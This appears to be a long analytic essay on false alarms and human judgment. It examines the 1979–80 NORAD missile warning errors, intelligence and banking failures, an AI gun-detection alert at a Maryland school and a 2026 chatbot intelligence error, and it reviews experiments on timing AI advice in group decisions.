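The second alarm had a simpler cause, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's test messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that its lines were open. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of attacking missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

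The false data first appeared at SAC at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The times in the table come mainly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first report to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
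| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| Between 12 and 32 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, Pacific Command launches its airborne command post, and NORAD confirms that there is no attack |
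| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC phoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Its staff were best placed to correct the error, but they did not know about it at first because they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

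Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Brown put the time at two or three minutes. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than the half hour or so an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. New false displays kept appearing, nobody knew where they came from, and the senators describe "an air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the data. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar stray data.

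### Acting before the assessment

Bomber crews started their engines before any conference had met and before NORAD had given a formal assessment. SAC could have taken this step without believing the warning on its screen, because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Brown explained to Carter that SAC took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The bombers could survive only by taking off before missiles arrived, and submarine-launched missiles could arrive very quickly.

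By the rule for acting on an uncertain alert, SAC did not overreact in what it believed or did. If losing the bombers would be a million times as harmful as starting their engines for nothing, starting them is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about one in a million. Crews can also switch the engines off again, as these crews did while still in their aircraft.

The calculation leaves out how the other side might respond. Reporters asked at the time whether Soviet officers who saw American forces preparing might raise their own alert and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed US defense official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Soviet intelligence was also developing a computer model to score signs of a Western attack. If a precaution can make the adversary's warning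 system register a greater threat, the potential harm is much greater than the fuel used and sleep lost.

Pacific Command's launch is harder to defend. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedure was to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff whenever such a conference began. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for hours. In the cascade models, people infer what others know from what those others do. Pacific Command's procedure relied on a similar inference, which was wrong this time because the officer who called the conference did not believe there was an attack.

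The conference could also spread participants' own errors. Budura's NORAD chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) notes that Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. If others had believed this report, they could have taken it as independent confirmation of the computer warning.

In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the computer's possible landing points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC again acted before the conference, changing its readiness two minutes earlier, at 9:30 p.m., according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Five minutes into the call, the officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

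### Why nobody went further

In both computer failures, the officers had evidence that did not come from the faulty computer. Satellites and one of the radar systems sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four command posts, and the displays of this data stayed blank. On June 3, the faulty computer's numbers also did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. A conference was a good way to discover this difference, since no post could have noticed it alone.

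If satellites and radars fail independently, the absence of detections from both is strong evidence against an attack. For example, if each would miss a mass attack one time in 100, finding nothing on either divides the odds of an attack by about 10,000. NORAD's screen added little evidence for an attack, because its numbers were supposed to come from those same sensors. The four command posts could look at the source of the alert, which helped them avoid counting it several times.

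The conference on October 3, 1979 was more difficult because the radar had detected a real object. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described joining the threat assessment call at four in the morning. A West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Four or five minutes before the predicted impact, Odom heard NORAD repeat, "we have high confidence in the system." Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should then have brought in Brown, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling from orbit.

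A group that simply deferred to the machine's reported confidence level would have escalated another step. Waiting also worked partly because of the missile's apparent target. Letting the time run out would have been much harder if the predicted target had been Washington.

### Requiring confidence before action

After June 3, NORAD's first repair was a program to catch the error if it returned. On June 6, while staff were trying to reproduce the fault, the program did not stop it from sending false missile warnings to the other posts. Bomber crews, whose instructions had not yet changed, started their engines again. The officers had seen the same fault three days earlier, and this time NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, nobody called a threat assessment conference, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

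The rules for readying SAC's forces changed that summer. According to Budura, SAC would now wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the system, or until warning data reached SAC directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater describe the change as an instruction to compare, under most conditions, NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers.

The rule does not cover every kind of false alarm. NORAD reported its confidence in the system separately from its judgment about whether an attack was happening. In October 1979, "high confidence" apparently meant that the radar was working and had tracked a real object, which was true. The rule would have let SAC ready its bombers that night. I inferred the last column of the table from the records, and the Air Force did not test it.

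| Date | Cause | What settled it | Would the new rule have held the bombers back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar tracked a falling rocket body | No second radar confirmed it, and the impact time passed | No |
| November 9, 1979 | Test data on live displays | The sensors were blank | Probably, though Brown reported that nobody readied them |
| March 1980 | A real Soviet launch with an unclear target | The missiles landed in Kamchatka | No |
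| June 3 and 6, 1980 | A faulty chip | The sensors were blank and the displays disagreed | Yes |

Waiting for a statement of confidence can also delay a response. On November 9, NORAD took six to eight minutes to reach a firm conclusion, while SAC could have ordered its crews to start engines in under two. The exception for direct sensor data limits the delay in a real attack, provided the sensors and their lines to SAC still work.

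Other repairs made it easier to see where a warning came from. NORAD added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, and its commander had to release every outgoing warning. Test messages, which had looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero, no longer did. The command posts kept a voice line open to identify false displays quickly. The Air Force built a separate test center for $16 million to keep simulated attacks out of the live system, according to GAO. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but was refused for lack of funds.

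Advance notice of tests had also helped. On March 6, 1980, before the test center was ready, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) explains that everyone involved had known about the test for 72 hours, so they recognized the mistake at once and no forces reacted. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that NORAD was still reporting false events after the repairs.

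### Did the system work, or was it lucky?

Brown concluded after November 1979 that events had vindicated the system, since people had caught the error before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater took the same view of June 1980, reasoning that the machines had produced false information but people had judged it correctly, and that many more steps lay between starting a bomber's engines and ordering an attack. In a more recent opinion piece at Warrior Maven, a defense website, a writer says that in some 40 years of discussing nuclear policy they have never heard of a threat conference that asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon.

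According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape for failures of organization and design. He also argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

The first coincidence was unlikely. If 55 test launches are spread evenly over a year, the chance that at least one falls within a particular 32-minute alert is about one in 300. A crisis is a bigger worry because it can last for weeks and because officers would think an attack more likely at the same time as more Soviet forces were moving and anyone who dismissed a warning would have more to explain if it proved true. All 147 conferences on possible threats took place when the superpowers were not in a direct military confrontation, so they are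 weak evidence of how the same people would behave during one.

After three false warnings in two weeks, Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious and was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one (the cry-wolf effect). Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, worried about complacency.

American officials had found it reassuring that lower-level officers resolved the November alarm without needing to involve the president. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, objected. In a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to Carter, he complained that the world could apparently come to the brink without the president's knowledge. Both sides had a point, because keeping a false alarm at a low level spares a president from having to make a terrible decision on bad data, but it also means that the first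 military moves happen without the president's involvement.

The record fits a moderate version of each view. The officers were good at recognizing false alarms when computers reported missiles that no sensor had detected, and this was due to skill and design as much as luck. They were less well protected against errors in which a working radar misidentified a real object. Nobody has evidence on how they would have done in a crisis.

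### AI and the blank screens

The 2026 debate about AI in nuclear early warning is partly about who makes the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers the highest-level conference, which the United States had never held as of 1980. People ordered the aircraft to move during lower-level conferences, following standing rules after a computer display changed.

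AI might help at those levels, for instance by detecting that a warning has no sensor data behind it. It could also remove evidence that officers relied on, if it combined satellite and radar data into a single score instead of showing them separately. Training such a system would also be difficult. None of the 3,850 display conferences concerned a real attack on North America, so developers would have to use simulations to train it to recognize one. In November 1979, NORAD's staff at first could not tell a simulated attack from a real one.

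## Inquiries into single failures in intelligence, banking and a school

Officers at the missile-warning posts caught their computers' errors because they could compare the displays with the sensors that fed them. People in six other cases could also check a signal in some way. Some never did, others checked late or dismissed the result, and in one school the check worked but the principal didn't see the result.

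| Case | What the signal suggested | The machine's part | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt and Syria were about to attack | None, apart from cameras and listening equipment | Discounted it until the day of the attack |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Traders were taking too much risk | Software computed the risk | Raised limits and changed the model |
| Soviet Union, early 1980s | The danger of an American attack was growing | A computer turned thousands of factors into a score | Prepared for war |
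| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq was making chemical weapons | Satellites took pictures, which people interpreted | Believed it |
| Baltimore County, 2025 | A student might have a gun | AI software flagged a camera image | Sent police after staff had canceled the alert |
| Middle East, 2026 | A Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Prepared to board, then checked |

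### Israel, October 1973

In early October 1973, Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal and Syrian troops along the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence knew about both buildups and learned that the Soviet Union was flying out its advisers' families. Officers had to piece together a warning from agents' reports, photographs and intercepted messages, without a machine to compute one.

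Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely and told the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, and the government so. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the southern command, wrote that Egypt's announced exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass this on. The army put its regular forces on high alert on October 5. It began calling up the reserves, who made up most of its strength, only on the morning of October 6, after an Egyptian source warned of an attack that day. The attack began that afternoon.

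A false alarm in the spring may have contributed. Elazar had ordered a partial mobilization in the face of similar signs, although Zeira considered war unlikely then too. It cost about $10 million by the usual estimate, and no attack came. (Historians disagree about whether Egypt was bluffing or postponed a real attack.)

One false alarm justifies only a small change of mind. Suppose Israel's leaders had thought two rates equally likely, with such signs leading to war either half the time or one time in twenty. After spring passed without war, their estimate of the chance of war at the next warning should have fallen from about 28% to 21%. But the episode also made Zeira look like the better forecaster, and in October he again advised that war was unlikely.

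The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, put more weight on a belief that officers called "the conception". They assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They held this belief before the spring, so it could have led to the same mistake even without the false alarm.

Israel also had secret listening devices inside Egypt that might have settled the question. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira resisted switching them on, while Elazar and the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, believed they were already working. If so, the lack of warnings from the devices falsely reassured both men.

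### JPMorgan, 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Software estimated the office's *value at risk*, a loss it should exceed on only about one day in twenty. Managers received an alert if the estimate passed a set limit. In January 2012, it passed the office's limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too.

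Managers responded by temporarily raising both limits. At the end of the month, they also introduced a new model, which cut the office's calculated value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013). The traders had not halved their actual risk, and they kept adding to their positions. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

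Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that approval for changing how the bank measured risk went up to its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and that the London office broke its risk rules 330 times in the first four months of the year. That's about four breaches per working day, but they were not 330 separate pieces of evidence, because one oversized portfolio can breach several limits every day until someone shrinks it.

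The bank's own task force later found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that employees updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The formula error made the portfolio look less risky. Changing a model after an alert can be reasonable, since models are sometimes wrong, but people who want an alert to stop have little reason to look for errors in a model that stops it.

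The office had at least two ways to check the model. Another of the bank's measures projected in late February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure was close to the real loss partly by luck, because the measure estimated an extreme outcome, not a likely one. The office could also have compared the model with its actual losses, but Mother Jones reports that managers had pressed traders to understate these by some $660 million. The bank's regulator received reports of the breaches but was paying more attention to parts of the bank that it considered riskier.

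Unlike nurses with alarm fatigue, JPMorgan's managers did respond, but they changed the alarm and left the risk alone.

### The Soviet RYaN model

Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for a surprise American nuclear attack, according to a CIA study (1997). Their new program for collecting information was known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, also ran a computer model with nearly the same name. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, explains that the model compared Soviet and American strength. It was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that attacking first might be justified.

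The model set American power at 100. Its operators thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. A falling score was therefore both a forecast of what the other side might do and an argument for starting a war.

People supplied the computer's inputs. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's description of a database with more than 40,000 weighted elements, and people had to choose each element and weight. KGB officers abroad also looked for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later explained that his colleagues reported alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters could then treat reports it had prompted as independent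 evidence.

Soviet leaders recalled reservists, lengthened military service and held drills for surviving a sudden attack. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the fear behind these steps was genuine.

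How much the computer contributed is much less certain. The board thought that the Soviets depended heavily on it, but Soviet leaders had many other reasons to be afraid, including American missiles that were about to arrive in Europe. The model may have changed the leaders' beliefs or only put a number on them. *In Pursuit of the Essence of War*, a paper quoted by the National Security Archive, describes a Soviet method, perhaps this one, whose results were supposedly "highly objective, empirically provable". That would have made the score hard to dispute. The National Security Archive acknowledges some historians' complaint that research on the war scare keeps returning to "the same scanty evidence".

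Nobody could test the model against a real American surprise attack, because there had never been one. The best available check was to ask the officers who collected the information what they thought of it. Gordievsky's account suggests that many would have expressed skepticism if they could have done so safely.

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles of either.

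Some of the evidence for chemical weapons came from satellite pictures of suspected sites, where analysts saw trucks of a type they associated with moving such weapons. The satellites only took the pictures, and the analysts decided what the trucks meant. They passed their conclusions to the people writing the estimate, who passed their own to the president and Congress.

During 2002, the sites seemed to become busier. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that satellites had also been photographing them more often, which probably explained at least some of the increase. If trucks visit a site one day in ten, a satellite that photographs it on 10 days a month will catch them about once, and one that photographs it on 30 days will catch them about three times, even though the trucks come no more often. Dividing the sightings by the number of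 pictures would have exposed the error.

Analysts made a similar mistake with reports from people. An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, a story he had invented, and US agencies received about 100 reports based on what he said. Because the reports all came from one man, they were no more independent than three clinicians' opinions about one alert.

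The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) blamed "groupthink". It found that agencies shared the assumption that Iraq had weapons programs, so they read ambiguous evidence as proof and neglected other explanations. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that the term describes small, close groups, whereas these analysts worked in separate agencies and other countries' intelligence services had reached much the same view. He also thought the assumption was plausible, because Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

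Jervis's objection affects which remedy would have worked. If analysts gave in to one another, collecting their opinions privately would have helped. If they each started from the same assumption, their private opinions would have agreed too, and the agencies would have needed new facts. UN inspectors began to provide some in November 2002 and found no active weapons programs, but the US government took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

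### A Baltimore County school, October 2025

On October 20, 2025, software from Omnilert flagged a possible gun in an image from a camera at Kenwood High School in Maryland. Police later drew their guns on the student in the image, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of chips.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

| Time | What happened |
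|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The reviewers did their job within two minutes. Under the school system's rules, only the safety department could decide whether to call the police, and other staff received alerts only for their information. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its report at length. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, which could easily have hidden the text announcing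 the cancellation. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

Thousands of alerts had gone out since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A principal who saw only the alert would have been right to call if missing a gun was at least 99 times as harmful as a needless armed response. Many people would accept that ratio in a school, though a needless response can also end in a shooting. Once trained reviewers had checked the image and canceled the alert, a gun was far less likely. The principal was mistaken about the alert's status, but did not necessarily trust the software too much.

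The message also became more definite as people passed it on. The software had flagged a possible gun for review, but the officers who came were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. They could not have known from that description that the alert came from a computer or that three people had already rejected it.

According to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the school system's use of the software. The alert went to reviewers as designed, but the system was also set up to send it to a dozen people who had no part in the review. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, moving everyone from text messages to the Omnilert app, and training executive staff and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm who had attended the original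 training because the school system gave them no attendance logs.

Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part in both the software's alert and the decision to call the police. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it does not use race. But software can make more errors with one group than another even if race is not an input, and checking for this would require comparing false alerts across groups. The finding also doesn't address whether race influenced the people who acted on the alert.

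### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. That September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the intelligence was false and that the military had nearly acted on it.

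ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes how CNN's sources described the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

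Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. They could have checked this at the start by asking which document or intercept identified the cargo.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the commanders who began preparations can hardly have trusted the report because a machine wrote it, since officials apparently discovered only at the last moment that AI had been involved. The commanders trusted it because it looked like the work of a trained analyst whose colleagues had reviewed it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations, told Keating that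 bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident without being able to see where the information came from.

The chatbot had already merged its sources into one conclusion, so those who received the report on the ship had nothing like the blank screen that made missile-warning officers suspicious in November 1979.

The evidence for all this is thin. CNN relied on four unnamed sources. In the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the preparations for boarding and two described the aircraft, with one source describing both. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and reports in many other outlets repeated CNN's story and did not confirm it. The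 source who said that the report "almost started a war" was guessing how China would have reacted.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the best-known explanation of why people miss warnings. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before it attacked the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941, and officials had many other clues that war was near. Wohlstetter called a clue to the coming attack a *signal*, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around it *noise*. She argued that officials failed because of the noise, not because they lacked signals. Each clue has several reasonable explanations until an attack shows which clues mattered.

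One of the last signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor came from radar. That morning, operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call knew that American bombers were due from California, so he reasonably assumed these were the bombers and told the operators not to worry.

Some apparent signals are noise. Officials might receive 10,000 irrelevant messages, each with a one in 1,000 chance of seeming to point to a particular target. After an attack on Hawaii, investigators would find about ten messages that seemed to point there. They would have found about as many if the attack had been on Panama or the Philippines.

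The historian David Kahn took this doubt further in 1991. He argued that American intelligence had not missed the signal in the noise, because Japan had kept the plan out of its diplomatic messages and no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If so, sorting the existing information better would not have been enough without better sources. Kahn's objection is convincing about the intercepted messages but does not apply to the radar, which did detect the attack.

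Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor fits Israel in 1973, where signs of war were mixed with signs of a routine exercise. It explains little about JPMorgan, whose managers understood the alerts and changed the limits. The agencies assessing Iraq had the opposite problem, since they found a signal in what was mostly noise. An organization that responds to Pearl Harbor by taking weak clues more seriously becomes more likely to repeat the Iraq error.

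### Can warning failures be eliminated?

Richard Betts, a political scientist who had worked on a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. In his view, the worst ones happen because evidence is ambiguous and leaders, often short of time, interpret it through what they already expect. A lack of information is seldom the cause. Reforms can help, but each has a drawback that can cause the next failure. Planning for the worst case produces expensive false alarms, which make people doubt real ones. An official whose job is to argue against every consensus soon becomes easy to ignore, and adding reviewers slows down the response.

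A group that tries to miss nothing has to respond to many harmless cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a group could catch the ten real ones that the machine missed only by responding to every unflagged case, which would add 9,405 needless responses. Better machines and procedures reduce the number of needless responses, but they don't eliminate them as long as real and harmless cases can look alike.

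But Betts's argument is about whether failures will ever stop, and most organizations would be happy with fewer. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared attacks that succeeded with ones that the authorities prevented, and concluded that warnings tend to work when they are specific and reach leaders who are ready to listen. In 1942, for example, the US Navy knew where and roughly when Japan would attack at Midway, and its commander believed his codebreakers. Several of the failures since then also had simple remedies that required no difficult trade-off. For instance, displaying a cancellation on top of the image it refers to does not make a school more likely to miss a gun.

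In 1984, US intelligence twice assured the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that analysts should instead have set out several explanations and weighted each by how likely it was to be right and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it.

The figures in this example are invented, but the three explanations are the board's.

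| Why Soviet leaders talked of war | Chance it is right | Harm if the US wrongly rejects it | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the American buildup | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 35% | 1 | 0.35 |
| Genuine fear of an American attack | 15% | 20 | 3 |

The least likely explanation calls for the most caution. A group asked only for its best guess would report propaganda and leave out the 15%. During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs that parts of the Soviet forces were on unusual alert and chose not to respond. The board thought the officers chose correctly but acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the signs might mean. The board's proposal makes a wrong best guess less dangerous, but it doesn't refute Betts, since someone still has to estimate the weights and may get them badly wrong.

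### What a single case can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. At Kenwood, police responded to an AI alert after reviewers had canceled it, and at JPMorgan, managers silenced an alert by changing the model. A case can also rule out explanations if its record shows who knew what and when. The Kenwood timeline shows that the reviewers did not over-rely on the software, so training them to be more skeptical would not have prevented the incident.

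These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because inquiries follow disasters and scandals. A headquarters might receive 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are true.

| | True warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 18 | 98 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 882 |

Suppose both of the true warnings that the headquarters dismissed lead to disasters and official inquiries, but only the two most embarrassing of the 98 needless responses lead to inquiries. Anyone who read the four inquiries would conclude that the headquarters ignores real warnings as often as it overreacts to false ones, although needless responses were 49 times as common. They also wouldn't learn that 882 of its 884 dismissals were correct. Secrecy distorts the sample further. The public knows about the Chinese ship because people talked to reporters, and there may have been other false reports that officers caught quietly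 or never caught at all.

Hindsight affects how investigators read the cases they do see. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator who knows that Egypt attacked will find it hard to judge how convincing the signs looked on October 5.

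Inquiries also have to decide whom to blame, which is different from finding causes. The Agranat Commission held Zeira and Elazar responsible but cleared Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, of direct responsibility, and many Israelis protested. JPMorgan and the Baltimore school system each investigated themselves, so they had an interest in finding causes they could fix without admitting too much. It is easier to correct a spreadsheet formula or an overlooked text message than a group's willingness to accept whichever number lets it carry on.

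## Tests of ways to bring an AI advisor into a meeting

An AI advisor in 2026 can explain why it suspects an infection, reply to a doctor's objection and word its answer differently for a nurse, none of which a bedside alarm can do. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested an advisor of this kind in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Their software, built on GPT-5, checked a group's chat every ten seconds. It rated how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or challenge an early consensus, and wrote a message only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100.

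Advisors have also become more accurate, so groups' greater readiness to follow a machine is more likely to help them than it was with COMPAS, where they gained little. Discounting advice, as pairs did with strangers' estimates, does more harm when the advice is better. Cascades should also be rarer if members ask the advisor for its reasons. If those reasons include the patient's fast pulse, the nurse has an obvious opportunity to bring up the physiotherapy.

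When real cases are rare, a large share of even a very accurate advisor's alerts can be false (the base-rate problem). Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are real, and an advisor flags 99% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It sends 99 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about a third of its alerts are false.

Groups may find it harder to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Three clinicians who each question the same advisor can come to the meeting with three differently worded arguments, all based on one chart. If an alarm had sounded three times instead, they would much more easily recognize it as a single piece of evidence.

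### Advice early or late in the discussion

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. Teams that received the advice earlier adopted it more readily and made better decisions. They also put less effort into working out together how the available facts related to the outcome. In the second experiment, early advice worsened the performance of teams that had a poor algorithm.

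Adopting more advice helps only if the advice is right more often than the team when they disagree. A hospital that has not tested a newly installed system on its own patients doesn't know whether that is true. Losing joint reasoning could also do harm later, if the team needs the understanding it builds to notice when the algorithm goes wrong.

An advisor can contribute facts early without recommending anything. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) gave 47 teams of four a hidden profile about which of five energy drinks would make the most money. A chatbot posted the same three facts to every team, each of which only one or two members had read. It began either at the start of a 15-minute discussion or halfway through. Teams with the early chatbot scored 8.24 out of 12 for their rankings, and teams with the late one scored 6.54. (The published test statistic doesn't match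 its p-value, but the averages and spreads imply that chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.)

The late teams had half as long to use the facts, which could explain the whole difference. But members of the early teams also rated their teammates' information as more valuable, and Yan and Gurkan suggest that the chatbot set an example of sharing.

A larger experiment suggests that groups benefit more from a language model before they start to narrow their options. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task, with 15 minutes to collect ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review. Some teams could use a language model only while collecting ideas, and others only while selecting. Expert raters scored proposals from the teams with earlier access 0.62 standard deviations higher for creativity.

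When selection began, the early teams had about 20 ideas and the late teams had about four. The early teams kept fewer than three. The late teams asked the model for more ideas and submitted some of its text without posting it in the team chat. Only the member who asked the model could see its answer, so its late ideas could end up in the team's result without the others having seen them. The same could happen in a meeting if one doctor quietly consults a chatbot near the end.

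Huang and colleagues argue that AI contributions help when they arrive before a group compares its options, regardless of how much time has passed. Their argument concerns product design, which differs from judging a rare danger, but it fits the earlier finding that teams discount advice once they have agreed on an answer.

An advisor could also speak only when its advice is likely to improve a decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested an algorithm that did this with individuals, who made better decisions than people who received advice on a fixed schedule. In a meeting, though, members might take the advisor's silence as approval.

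### Writing down an answer first

People who commit to an answer before they see a machine's answer tend to follow the machine less. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. When they had to record a provisional finding first, they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

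In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, doctors who saw AI advice after making their own diagnosis performed best, and those who had no advice performed worst. The doctors who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice first.

If writing first makes people reject right and wrong advice equally, it does harm whenever the AI is better than they are, but if it helps them tell right advice from wrong, it is useful even with an excellent AI. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* gives an example of the possible harm. People tried to predict whether contestants in a television game show would cooperate, a task at which algorithms did much better. They relied less on the algorithm's flags if they saw them after the video, although relying on them more would probably have improved their predictions.

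Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's may also make people less willing to change it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved problems and then saw an AI's answers. When the answers differed, people who had initially been more confident in their own were less likely to switch. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it makes them more likely to dismiss good advice.

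People can also work on parts of a problem without seeing the AI's overall answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them more accurate when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show this difference. A team could ask "Is the sensor attached?" and "Has the patient just exercised?" before anyone asks the advisor whether the patient is infected.

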